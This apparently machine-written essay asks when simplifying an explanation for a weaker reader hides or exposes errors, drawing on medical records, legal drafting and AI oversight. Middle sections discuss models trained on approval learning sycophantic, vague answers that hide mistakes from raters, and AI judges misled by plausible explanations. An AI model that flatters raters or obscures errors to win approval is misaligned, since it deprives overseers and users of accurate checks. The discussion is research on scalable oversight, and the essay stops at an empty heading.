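# When simplifying explanations for a weaker reader hides errors and when it exposes them

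## What simplifying can do to a mistake

To simplify an explanation is to rewrite it so that someone who knows less than its author can follow and judge it. Hospitals simplify records for patients, tax authorities simplify the tax code for taxpayers, and AI developers have begun to train models to write answers that people and smaller models can check. Each of these audiences is a weaker reader, a person or model that must judge an explanation it could not have produced. A rewrite can help such a reader catch a mistake in the original, but it can also hide the mistake or add a new one. Sometimes a single word determines which of these happens.

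In a made-up case, a hospital note says "s/p L TKA", short for "status post left total knee arthroplasty", which means that the patient's left knee joint has been replaced. The surgeon actually operated on the right knee, as planned, but someone typed L for R. The patient has a scar on the right knee and could easily correct the note, but cannot understand it. The hospital then sends the patient a letter in plain language. If the letter says "We replaced your left knee", the patient will spot the mistake. If it says only "You had knee surgery", which is true, the patient has no reason to object, and the L stays in the record, where the next physiotherapist or surgeon may act on it.

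Patients report mistakes of this kind in real notes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) quotes a patient whose note named the wrong eye for upcoming surgery. Another was referred for physical therapy on the wrong body part, which led to two more clinic visits and delayed the treatment.

### Inherited and introduced errors

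The L in the knee note is an inherited error, meaning that it was already in the original, and a simplified version may expose or hide it. An introduced error is one that simplifying adds. Abbreviations create many opportunities for introduced errors because one abbreviation can have several meanings. *No BLT*, an article on acronyms in the medical record, lists chest pain, cerebral palsy and cleft palate among the meanings of "CP", and both "bending, lifting, or twisting" and "bilateral lung transplantation" among those of "BLT". A simplifier who picks the wrong meaning gives the patient a clear sentence that says something the doctor didn't mean. Summaries can also introduce errors. One patient told Bell and colleagues about a physician who had read only the summary of a pathology report. The summary listed two positive lymph nodes where the detailed report listed three, a difference that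 changes the stage of a cancer.

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) sorts such errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions. In the knee letter, "We replaced your left knee because of arthritis" would insert a reason that the note does not give, "You had knee surgery" would delete the side, and "We replaced your left hip" would substitute one joint for another. The paper relates these errors to precision, the share of the simplified text's content that also appears in the original, and recall, the share of the original's content that survives. Both compare the two texts with each other, not with the facts, so a rewrite with perfect precision and recall carries over every mistake in the original. A reviewer who compares "We replaced your left knee" with the note will find that they agree. The reviewer needs another source, such as the operating list or the patient's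 leg, to see that both are wrong.

A simplifier who happens to know the truth may correctly write "We replaced your right knee" in the patient's letter even though the note is wrong. Unless somebody also corrects the note, the record stays wrong and the patient has no reason to suspect it.

Omissions are harder to classify than false statements, since every simplification leaves something out. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) treats the loss of a fact as an error only if the fact was important, and makes importance depend on the goal of the rewrite. A leaflet on when to shower after surgery can omit the side of the operation, but a letter meant to let patients check their records must include it. Some omissions also mislead. If the surgeon wrote that the patient can walk on the leg "with crutches", then "You can walk on the leg from today" introduces an error. "You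 had knee surgery" gives the patient no false belief about the operation, but it leaves out which knee, the one detail the patient could have challenged.

Rules against deception do not easily cover this last case. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how its AI model Claude should behave, says Claude should never try to create false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". That rule covers a writer who omits the side of the operation to conceal the mix-up. A well-meaning writer who omits it to save the patient some reading hides the error just as well, but is not trying to create a false impression.

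### Understanding a text and catching its mistakes

Comprehension is how well a reader can answer questions about what a text says, whether or not the text is right. Error detection is how often a reader rejects a wrong claim, and false acceptance is how often a reader accepts one. In the case of the knee letter, a patient who answers "left" to "Which knee does the letter mention?" is correct on a comprehension test. To succeed on a test of error detection, the same patient has to say that the letter is wrong.

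| Version | Can the patient report what it says? | Can the patient catch the wrong side? |
|---|---|---|
| "s/p L TKA" | No | No |
| "We replaced your left knee" | Yes | Yes |
| "You had knee surgery" | Yes | No |

A patient usually has to understand a line before disputing it, as the top row suggests. The lower two rows would score alike on a comprehension test, but only one of them lets the patient find the error. Counting rejections is not enough either, because a patient who disputes every line will catch all the mistakes but also reject all the correct statements. Researchers therefore measure how well a reader distinguishes right claims from wrong ones (discriminability, or d′) separately from how readily the reader accepts claims of any kind (the acceptance threshold).

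Simplifying may also affect a reader's confidence. A patient who reads "s/p L TKA" knows they don't understand it and may ask a nurse. The same patient, reading "You had knee surgery", has no such prompt to ask and may feel sure that the record is correct. If people react this way, simpler text could make them more confident but less likely to find the error. Ideally, readers would be more confident when the text is right than when it is wrong. Anthropic states a similar aim for AI, that human trust should be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted".

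### What a simplifier can change

A simplifier can alter an explanation's wording, length, exceptions and numbers. Plainer wording lets readers connect a claim to things they already know, but a bad paraphrase replaces it with a claim the author never made. Cutting a six-page discharge summary to half a page may leave a faulty line where the patient will notice it, or remove it. A rule without its exceptions is short enough for people to test against their own case, but it gives the wrong answer to the people the exceptions were meant for. For example, "Take ibuprofen for the pain" can be dangerous advice for a patient on blood thinners. "2 in 100 patients get an infection" is easier to picture than "an incidence of 0.02" and just as easy to correct, whereas "infection is rare" is so vague that hardly any fact could contradict it.

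Precise numbers can be awkward to read, but they can also help a reader catch a dangerous mistake. Bell and colleagues quote a patient who noticed that an infusion dose was wrong by a factor of ten. The patient could not have spotted the error if the note had used only the phrase "your usual dose".

These changes tend to occur together. "You had knee surgery" is plainer than the original, but it also leaves out which knee and the kind of operation. If patients miss more errors in the new version, the cause may be the missing detail rather than the plainer words. Testing a rewrite as a whole makes it hard to tell which change helped or hurt.

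### Who the weaker reader is

In law, the weaker reader is typically someone who is bound by a document they did not help draft, such as a tenant with a lease or a taxpayer with a page of official guidance. The taxpayer could not have written the tax code but still has to decide whether the guidance gives the right answer for their household.

Medicine has several such readers. Trial volunteers read consent forms. People without research training read plain-language summaries, short accounts of a study or record that communicate research to nonexperts (Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues, 2022, *Plain language summaries*). Patients now read notes that clinicians once wrote mainly for each other, and those notes contain abbreviations. An estimated 100 million US residents looked at their health records online in 2020, according to *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension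 of Their Health Records* (Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues, 2022). Since April 2021, federal rules have required providers to make electronic health information freely accessible.

In AI evaluation, the weaker reader may be a paid rater who compares two answers, a user who must decide whether to act on one, or a smaller model that scores a larger model's output. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe users who receive arguments they could not have produced, such as multistep derivations and audits of long schedules. They point out that a user cannot decide whether to accept a claim just by reading the argument for it. In their proposed review procedure, a question that only asks for clarification may guide later checks but does not count as evidence. This is the same distinction as the one between comprehension and error detection in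 the knee letter.

Experts can be weaker readers too. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, described the result as almost unreadable for people. Mathematicians could therefore check a proof they could hardly read, whereas a patient who is told "You had knee surgery" understands the sentence but can't use it to check anything. Formal checking only works for claims that someone can state in formal language, however,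 and most of what doctors, tax offices and chatbots explain can't be stated that way.

Developers have a practical reason to care about what these readers can follow. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. When the ratings come from people who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, the model learns to produce whatever else those people liked about the answer. People matter even when software does the rating. For example, OpenAI checks its grading rubrics against sample responses that humans have labelled as compliant or not. Ratings are more reliable when the rater can check the explanation, and a smaller model that can do the checking could cover far more answers than human raters have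 time for. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) let one model solve a problem and train a second, called the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a weaker checker can verify it. This is meant to avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so catching the error depends on whether the checker can see it in the clearer version.

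### How far the comparison with patients and taxpayers goes

Lawyers, doctors and civil servants were rewriting difficult documents for lay readers long before language models did. AI developers now face some of the same choices, such as which details to keep and whether a shorter text serves its reader better. But those earlier writers were not usually trying to detect errors. The International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?* gives the standard definition, which is that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. The International Organization for Standardization based its plain-language standard, whose first part appeared in 2023, on that definition. The definition does not require the information to be correct, so "We replaced your left knee" is just as plain if the surgeon replaced the right one.

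Most studies of plain language have measured comprehension. Better comprehension removes one obstacle to detecting errors, the one that stopped the patient from reading "s/p L TKA", but it does not show that readers reject more false claims.

The comparison is also weak because patients can check what they read against what they already know. Patients "hold unique knowledge about themselves and their care", as Bell and colleagues put it. One patient quoted in *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes* liked to see that the notes were "consistent with the conversation I have had with my doctor". In the knee example, the patient can spot the error mainly because of this private knowledge. A stranger would find "We replaced your left knee" just as clear but couldn't tell that it is false. A rater who grades an AI system's answer to a chemistry question is usually in the stranger's position.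 Plain wording alone doesn't give that rater anything to compare the claim with, so somebody has to provide a check from elsewhere.

The contrast is one of degree. A person who asks a chatbot to summarize their own lease or repair their own program knows things the model may not. Patients, for their part, know little about much of their own care. The patient in the example can confirm the side of the operation but probably not that a full replacement was the right choice over a lesser procedure. Taxpayers know their income and their children's ages, so they can tell when guidance does not fit their circumstances, but a misstated rule may look as good to them as a correct one. Findings about patients and taxpayers should carry over to AI evaluation best when the rater also independently knows some fact that the explanation could contradict.

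A model in training can also have different incentives from the people who write public leaflets. A tax authority publishes one leaflet for everybody and does not rewrite it after each reader's reaction. Its drafters may well prefer a vague phrase that attracts no complaints, but they aren't rewarded for each satisfied reader. A model can be. If it writes the knee letters for thousands of patients and earns a reward for every thumbs-up, "We replaced your left knee" will draw a thumbs-down from each patient whose record has the wrong side, while "You had knee surgery" will offend none of them. Training on those ratings would push the model towards the vague sentence, even though no one had asked for vagueness, and the patients would lose the version that exposed the errors.

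In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for GPT-4o, among other changes, and the update made the model noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. The company withdrew the update within days and concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Human drafts mostly show what simplifying does when the writer is trying to be clear and gets little feedback. A model that learns from its readers' approval could make the same kinds of changes as human writers and hide more mistakes in doing so.

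## Measuring whether readers can tell right from wrong

To test whether a rewrite hides mistakes, someone has to give readers text that contains known mistakes and count how many they catch. Whoever orders the rewrite should design this test before the writing starts. A team that waits until the simple version is finished can choose the measure that makes the rewrite look best, and may never notice claims that the rewrite dropped.

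### Setting up the test

The testers first list what the reader must be able to judge. For a letter after knee surgery, that might be the side and type of the operation, the dose of the painkiller and the date of the next visit. For each item, they prepare two copies of the source note, one with the item right and one with it wrong. Writers then simplify both copies without knowing which one contains the error.

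Adding the errors to the source lets the testers see what happens when a writer drops a mistaken "left" and writes only "You had knee surgery". If they added the errors to the finished letter instead, every error would be visible there.

Hospitals can't send false letters to real patients, but volunteers can play the patient after reading a short account of the patient's case. Each volunteer sees a given claim in only one form, right or wrong, and either accepts or rejects it. The testers also need a rule for claims in the source that the writer left out. The simplest is to count a claim as accepted unless the reader objects to it, so an error in the source counts as undetected if the reader raises no objection.

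Every version should have the same instructions and the same share of wrong claims. Readers who expect half the claims to be wrong will probably reject more of them than readers who expect none, and the testers could mistake that difference for an effect of the wording.

### Discriminability and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, applies wherever people have to tell two types of stimuli apart (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). Here, the stimuli are right and wrong claims. The hit rate, H, is the share of right claims that readers accept, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong claims that they accept. Error detection, the share of wrong claims that they reject, is therefore 1 − F.

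Signal detection theory assumes that a reader has some amount of evidence for each claim and accepts the claim if that amount exceeds a threshold. Right claims tend to produce more evidence than wrong ones, but the amounts overlap. In the standard version, the amounts for right and wrong claims follow two bell curves of equal width. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres.

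Both can be worked out from H and F with the function z, which converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the midpoint is at zero, right claims centre on d′/2 and wrong claims on −d′/2. It follows that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d′, and adding them gives c. These are the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models decide to act:

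d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means readers accept wrong claims as often as right ones. For example, if everyone accepts "You had knee surgery" whichever side the note gave, H equals F and d′ for the side of the operation is zero. A negative c means readers lean towards accepting claims, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as in this example, z is infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating the rates.

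Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* that people may believe a falsehood because they can't tell it from the truth or because they accept most of what they read. Training people to tell the two apart better would probably do little for those who accept nearly everything. Most people's threshold for accepting a claim is fairly low to begin with, since most of the information they meet is true.

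### A worked example

Suppose that readers judge 100 right and 100 wrong claims in an original text and in two simplified versions. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Wrong claims caught | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 40 | 60 | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Simple version A | 85 | 59 | 41 | 63% | 0.81 | −0.63 |
| Simple version B | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

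For the original, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Their difference is 0.78, and minus half their sum is −0.14.

Readers of version A catch 41 errors, where readers of the original caught 60. Accuracy falls by only two points, because version A's readers also accept more right claims, which nearly makes up for the extra errors they miss. Their d′ is almost the same, so they are about as good at telling right from wrong, but they are more willing to accept claims, right or wrong. Version B is an improvement because its readers accept more of the right claims and fewer of the wrong ones.

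With 100 claims of each kind and independent judgments, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so the rise from 0.78 to 0.81 could easily be due to chance. The fall in c and version B's gain in d′ are both more than three times their standard errors.

Accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare, as they are in most real documents. If only 5 claims in 100 were wrong and readers accepted correct and incorrect claims at the same rates as before, they would judge about 70% of claims correctly in the original, 83% in version A and 80% in version B. A hospital that chose by accuracy would pick version A, even though its readers miss 59% of the errors.

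### Plausible explanations and AI judges

An experiment on AI judges found much the same pattern as in version A. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images as well as text. Developers use such models to grade other models' answers. Each judge was given an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The experiment kept the answers fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation.

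The main part of their benchmark, JUPE, has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Sometimes the judge was given no explanation for the answer. Otherwise the judge read a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, the step-by-step reasoning a model had produced along with the answer, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

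Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. The plain justification lowered that figure by 12.7 percentage points, the step-by-step reasoning by 13.8 and the persuasive arguments by 12.5. The deliberately persuasive arguments therefore misled the judges no more than ordinary explanations did. Rejections of right answers also fell, from 23.3% to about 12%, so overall accuracy dropped only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

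In signal detection terms, the judges' acceptance threshold fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while mean d′ rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, which is no clear change. For the plain justification, the 95% interval for d′ ran from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest gain or loss remains possible. These averages can hide large changes in a single judge. When Qwen3-VL-8B saw step-by-step reasoning, its d′ rose by 0.25, yet the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 40.6% to 12.5%.

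Two control conditions help to explain the shift. In one, the judges read vacuous text about "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" that would fit any question, and they became slightly more inclined to reject answers (c rose by 0.08). In the other, they read reasoning borrowed from a different question in the same field. All 14 judges became more inclined to reject, c rose by 0.95 on average, and the share of right answers they rejected rose by 30.7 percentage points. An explanation therefore had to support the particular answer to make the judges more inclined to accept it.

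Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold rose by about the same small amount whether the text was plausible or vacuous, so the content seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's discriminability improved by 0.50 with the plain justification, but also by 0.29 with vacuous text, which contains nothing that could help. Explanations misled Luna, however, on a separate set of questions about locating objects in pictures.

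Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time by themselves, persuasive explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised rejections of wrong ones by a quarter on average, compared with explanations alone, but the effect varied, with one judge gaining 22.7 points and another losing one point.

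This experiment compares an explanation with no explanation, so it does not show that plainer wording lowers the threshold. Its judges were also models, not people. The six proprietary models ran at their lowest available reasoning setting, though asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect. The same method could still be used to test plainer wording. If Cai and colleagues had reported only accuracy, they would have found a drop of less than two points and might have concluded that explanations hardly matter.

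### What readability scores, quizzes and ratings measure

People who simplify texts usually judge the result by a readability formula, a comprehension quiz or readers' satisfaction. The best-known formula, Flesch-Kincaid, estimates the US school grade a reader needs. It comes from Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, a study for the US Navy:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

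"The patient underwent a left total knee arthroplasty" has 8 words and 15 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.875 − 15.59, or about 9.7. "We replaced your left knee" has 5 words and 6 syllables, and a grade of 0.5. Changing "left" to "right" doesn't change either score, because both words have one syllable.

Some of the formula's limits come from how it was developed. Kincaid and colleagues gave 531 Navy personnel passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. They set each passage's grade at the reading level where half the sailors could fill in at least 35% of the gaps, then fitted the formula to those grades. Sailors earned a mark for restoring the manual's original word, and would have earned it even if that word had made the passage false.

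The formula misjudged the difficulty of some of the passages it was built on. Sailors found a passage on when to salute much easier than predicted, at grade 5.8 instead of 9.3, perhaps because they already knew the rules. They found a passage on fibre rope harder than predicted, at 16.1 instead of 11.8. Kincaid and colleagues also noted that writers can easily cut sentences in two when a formula counts sentence length.

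Later research has added to the doubts about readability formulas. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) found that Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular readability measure in research on automatic plain-language summaries, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's ratings of 60 summaries. Most of the formulas they tried put one summary at college level or above, although readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease. The summary explained the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers but doesn't improve the score.

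The texts in JUPE show that grade level is a poor guide to how a text affects a reader's judgment. The supporting explanations averaged between grades 9.9 and 11.2, and the reasoning borrowed from other questions averaged 10.6. The two kinds of text were about equally hard to read by this measure, but the supporting explanations made judges more willing to accept answers, while the borrowed reasoning made them much less willing.

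A comprehension quiz has the clear advantage of involving actual readers, but *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) points out that the score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the text. The larger problem is that the answer key normally comes from the text, as with the knee letter. Even true/false questions ask whether a statement agrees with the text, though they look like a test of error detection.

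Satisfaction ratings measure whether readers liked a text, found it easy or felt they understood it. Readers who don't know that something is missing have no reason to rate the text lower.

A text can do well on all three measures and still hide a mistake. Suppose a hospital note gives the wrong knee and the wrong strength of painkiller, and the patient's letter reads: "Your knee operation went well. You can walk on it with crutches. Take your pills twice a day." Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is about 1.2. Patients could easily answer "What do you need for walking?" or "How often do you take your pills?", and many would be glad of such a short, friendly letter, but none of them could find either error in it.

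### What trials of plain language have tested

Most trials of plain language use only these three measures. The review by Stoll and colleagues gives a good picture of the outcomes studied for plain-language summaries, which include readability scores, enjoyment, ease of use, multiple-choice questions and how prepared readers felt to make a decision. Some studies asked readers to judge how good the evidence was, which is closer to checking a claim, but none of the listed outcomes is a count of the wrong claims readers rejected. The review does not cover legal documents or consent forms.

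More recent and larger trials have used similar outcomes. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge*, had 2,041 people read summaries of psychological research, then tested their knowledge and asked about their experience. *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* used ratings of difficulty, multiple-choice and true/false questions, and free recall. Simplification helped comprehension on the whole, and raised accuracy on one true/false question from 52% to 78%, but these gains don't show that readers became better at detecting errors.

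Misinformation researchers routinely test error detection by showing people both true and false items. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news much more accurate than false news, and were slightly better at doubting false items than at believing true ones. Trials of simplified documents could use the same design, giving some readers the original and others the rewrite.

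A proofreading experiment comes somewhat closer to that comparison. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) asked 48 people to correct passages containing errors in spelling, grammar and meaning. Some errors of meaning reversed a claim, for instance by swapping "smokers" and "nonsmokers". When the errors were unmarked, readers found and corrected 76% of the spelling mistakes but only 39% of the errors of meaning.

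Readers did not do significantly better on easy passages overall, though older readers fell further behind younger ones on the difficult passages. This is weak evidence about simplification, because the easy passages were stories and the difficult ones came from psychology textbooks, so readers never saw the same claims in both an easier and a harder form. The main score also didn't count correct words that readers wrongly changed, so a high score could reflect either skill at telling errors from correct words or a general readiness to find fault.

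## Rewording difficult sentences: evidence from legal drafting

Research on legal drafting compares easier and harder versions of the same text, which Shafto's proofreading experiment did not do. Since the 1970s, psychologists and linguists have changed the words and sentence structure of contracts and judges' instructions to juries, while trying to keep every condition in the text, and compared readers' performance on the two versions. Like most work on plain language, these studies measured comprehension and memory, not error detection.

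### What makes a legal sentence hard

"The boiler failed" is easy to follow. "The boiler that the plumber fixed failed" takes a little more effort, and many people can't follow "The boiler that the plumber that the landlord hired fixed failed" on a first reading, although it has only 11 words. The reader has to keep track of a boiler, a plumber and a landlord before reaching any verb, then match the verbs to them in reverse order: the landlord hired, the plumber fixed, the boiler failed. "The landlord hired a plumber, who fixed the boiler, which failed" gives the same facts in the same number of words, but the reader can match each verb to its subject immediately.

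Centre-embedding means placing one clause in the middle of another. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, link its difficulty to working memory, which holds only a little information at a time. Readers have to keep a subject there until they reach its verb, along with everything in between. The study found several times as many centre-embedded clauses in the United States Code as in any of the six other kinds of English it examined, including academic writing.

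Rare words add a different burden, because a reader who meets "lessee" and "lessor" has to remember each time which one is the tenant. Some legal terms also sound like familiar words. Plaintiff Magazine (2015) warns trial lawyers that jurors may hear "approximate" in "proximate cause", the legal term for a cause connected closely enough to the harm to make someone liable. A juror who makes that mistake may not realize there is anything to ask about.

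Passive verbs can leave out the person who has to act. "Notice shall be given within seven days" does not identify who must give notice, so neither party can object that the duty should fall on the other. A rewriter who makes the verb active has to name somebody, and may name the wrong person.

Definitions and exceptions often appear far from the rule they affect. Lasky (2019), in *The Impact of Cross-References*, asked 75 accounting students to solve tax problems using several sections of the US tax code. The students did much worse on problems that involved cross-references to exceptions, but slightly better on problems that involved other cross-references. Because Lasky used the code's own text, the problems that involved exceptions may also have been harder for other reasons.

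### Unpacking a clause that contains a mistake

Suppose a landlord agrees to pay for heating repairs as long as the tenant hasn't misused the system and reports faults promptly. The lease, which is invented, reads:

> The cost of repairing any fault in the Heating System (which expression includes the boiler, the radiators and all pipes serving the same) that the lessee has not occasioned by misuse and of which the lessee has notified the lessor within seven days of its occurrence shall be borne by the lessee.

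The last word should be "lessor". There are 44 words between "cost" and its verb, "shall be borne", and by then the reader has seen "lessee" twice and "lessor" once.

To unpack the clause, a rewriter first gives the definition its own sentence. The rewriter then changes "lessee" and "lessor" to "tenant" and "landlord" and turns the passive verb round, so that the person who pays comes first. The two conditions go at the end, one below the other:

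> The heating system includes the boiler, the radiators and all the pipes that serve them.
>
> The tenant must pay to repair a fault in the heating system if:
>
> - the tenant did not cause the fault by misusing the system, and
> - the tenant told the landlord about the fault within seven days of it happening.

The rewording keeps every condition and the inherited error, but the error is now hard to miss. The tenant has to pay when she has done everything right. She may remember that the landlord promised the opposite. Even someone who never heard the promise could notice something odd, because conditions like these normally excuse a tenant from paying.

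A stranger had no such clue in the knee letter. Unpacking a sentence can therefore help readers who have no private knowledge, if the mistake makes the text contradict itself or common sense. If the parties had agreed on ten days and the drafter had typed seven, the plain version would look sensible to anyone who wasn't there. All this is a prediction about readers that the drafting experiments did not test.

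### Jury instructions

A judge usually reads the jury its instructions aloud, so jurors can't go back to a sentence they didn't follow. The Jury Expert (2015) calls Charrow and Charrow (1979) the first psycholinguistic study of standard instructions. The researchers asked prospective jurors to listen to instructions and put them into their own words, and the paraphrases improved when the researchers rewrote the instructions. A paraphrase shows what a listener took the instruction to mean, which a multiple-choice answer may not. Randall and Graf (2014) cite this and later research as evidence that standard instructions confuse even highly educated jurors.

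Northeastern University's *Just language* (2018) cites a study in which more than half of former jurors misunderstood "preponderance of the evidence", the standard of proof in most civil cases. They thought it meant pondering the evidence slowly and carefully, or looking at the exhibits in the jury room. Jurors who believed this would be unlikely to notice if a lawyer misstated the standard in a closing speech.

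*Tackling Legalese* (2014) examined which features make legal language hard to understand. Volunteers heard six instructions and answered true/false questions about them. They did significantly worse on instructions with passive verbs and presupposed information (facts the speaker takes for granted), and significantly better on plain versions without these features. In the studies Randall (2019) describes, listeners also understood more when they could read along.

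Randall quotes one instruction with stacked negatives, "Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." A rewriter might change this to "Honest people often remember things wrongly", which is much clearer but makes a stronger claim, since something can be not uncommon without happening often.

Wording may also affect verdicts. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) discusses an experiment in which jargon made some participants more inclined to find the defendant guilty and less confident in their decisions. The article suggests that people sometimes mistake the discomfort of difficult language for suspicion of the defendant. If so, plainer testimony could make jurors less inclined to convict, but it would not necessarily make them better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

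### Contracts, for lay readers and for lawyers

Masson and Waldron (1994), in *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, redrafted contracts in three stages. They first removed or replaced archaic and redundant terms, then simplified the words and sentence structure, and finally defined the legal terms or replaced them with simpler ones. Readers paraphrased the contracts and answered questions about them. Simpler words and sentences reliably improved comprehension, but comprehension remained very low. The wrong answers suggested that people also struggle with the legal concepts, some of which conflict with what they already believe.

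Flatmates who sign a lease together, for instance, may assume that each owes only a share of the rent, when the lease makes each of them liable for all of it. Even if the lease says plainly, "If the others don't pay, you must pay the whole rent", one reader may still take it to mean a share, and another may understand it but reject it as a mistake.

In 2022, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tried to separate the causes of difficulty in contracts. They compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with other kinds of writing, then asked non-lawyers to read excerpts with and without particular features. MIT News' *Objection* reported that removing centre-embedding improved understanding and recall most. Replacing rare words with common ones also helped, but passives and unusual capitals made no difference. Dinerstein, in *Understanding Lawyers*, describes one of the experiments, in which 100 people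 each read six excerpts, three in legalese and three in simple English.

The finding on passives conflicts with *Tackling Legalese*. People listened to the jury instructions but read the contracts, and the harder instructions contained presupposed information as well as passives. Either difference might explain the conflict.

MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that non-lawyers typically recalled about 38% of a legal text and between 45% and 50% of a plain version. Better recall might help readers notice when two clauses contradict each other, because they have to remember the first when they reach the second. But the non-lawyers still forgot at least half of the plain version. In *What did I sign?*, an earlier experiment on contracts, people with more language experience understood more overall, but legalese reduced their comprehension about as much as everyone else's.

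Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, criticized the study in Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*. He called the study's example of a better clause "still a mess" and defended defining a term in the middle of a sentence. Such a definition interrupts the reader but saves a search through other pages.

The same three researchers then tested lawyers in two experiments, summarized in Martinez (2023). In the first, lawyers recalled about 45% of the contracts in legalese and just over 50% of the plain ones, according to MIT News. Lay readers with a plain contract thus remembered roughly as much as lawyers with a traditional one. In the second, more than 100 other lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written, more likely to win a client's signature and just as enforceable in court.

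### Court opinions rewritten by AI

Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, tested an early attempt to have a language model do the rewriting. They had GPT-4 summarize 15 prominent US Supreme Court cases, then rewrite each summary for a seventh-grade reader (about age 12 or 13). In July 2023, 120 people each read about five cases. For each case, they were randomly shown either GPT-4's version or one by legal professionals on the website Justia. The AI versions scored about 65 for reading ease and Justia's about 30, where higher is easier.

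Readers of both versions did well at naming the area of law, with 96% of answers correct. They found it harder to identify which way the court had decided, a question with two possible answers. Readers of the AI versions got this right about 80% of the time, which Ash and colleagues report as an 11% increase over readers of Justia's. Readers also found the AI versions clearer, especially if they had no college degree. The two kinds of summary probably differed in content and length as well as wording, so the plain sentences may not explain all of the improvement.

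A legal professional who knew the cases read all the AI summaries and judged them faithful to the opinions. But the summary of *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 abortion case, leaves out part of an earlier legal test. According to the summary, a law fails this test if it creates "a big obstacle" to abortion before viability, the stage at which a fetus could live outside the womb. Under the court's original test, from 1992, a law was also invalid if its purpose was to create such an obstacle, whatever its effect. Neither of the quiz questions could have revealed this omission.

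Ash and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write "in a way to persuade a reader to agree" with the court, because earlier drafts had added counterarguments and commentary. This instruction makes sense if readers only need to learn what the majority argued, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge whether the argument is sound, since the summary pushes them towards accepting it. Ash and colleagues were still investigating whether the summaries changed readers' minds.

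### The dispute over terms of art

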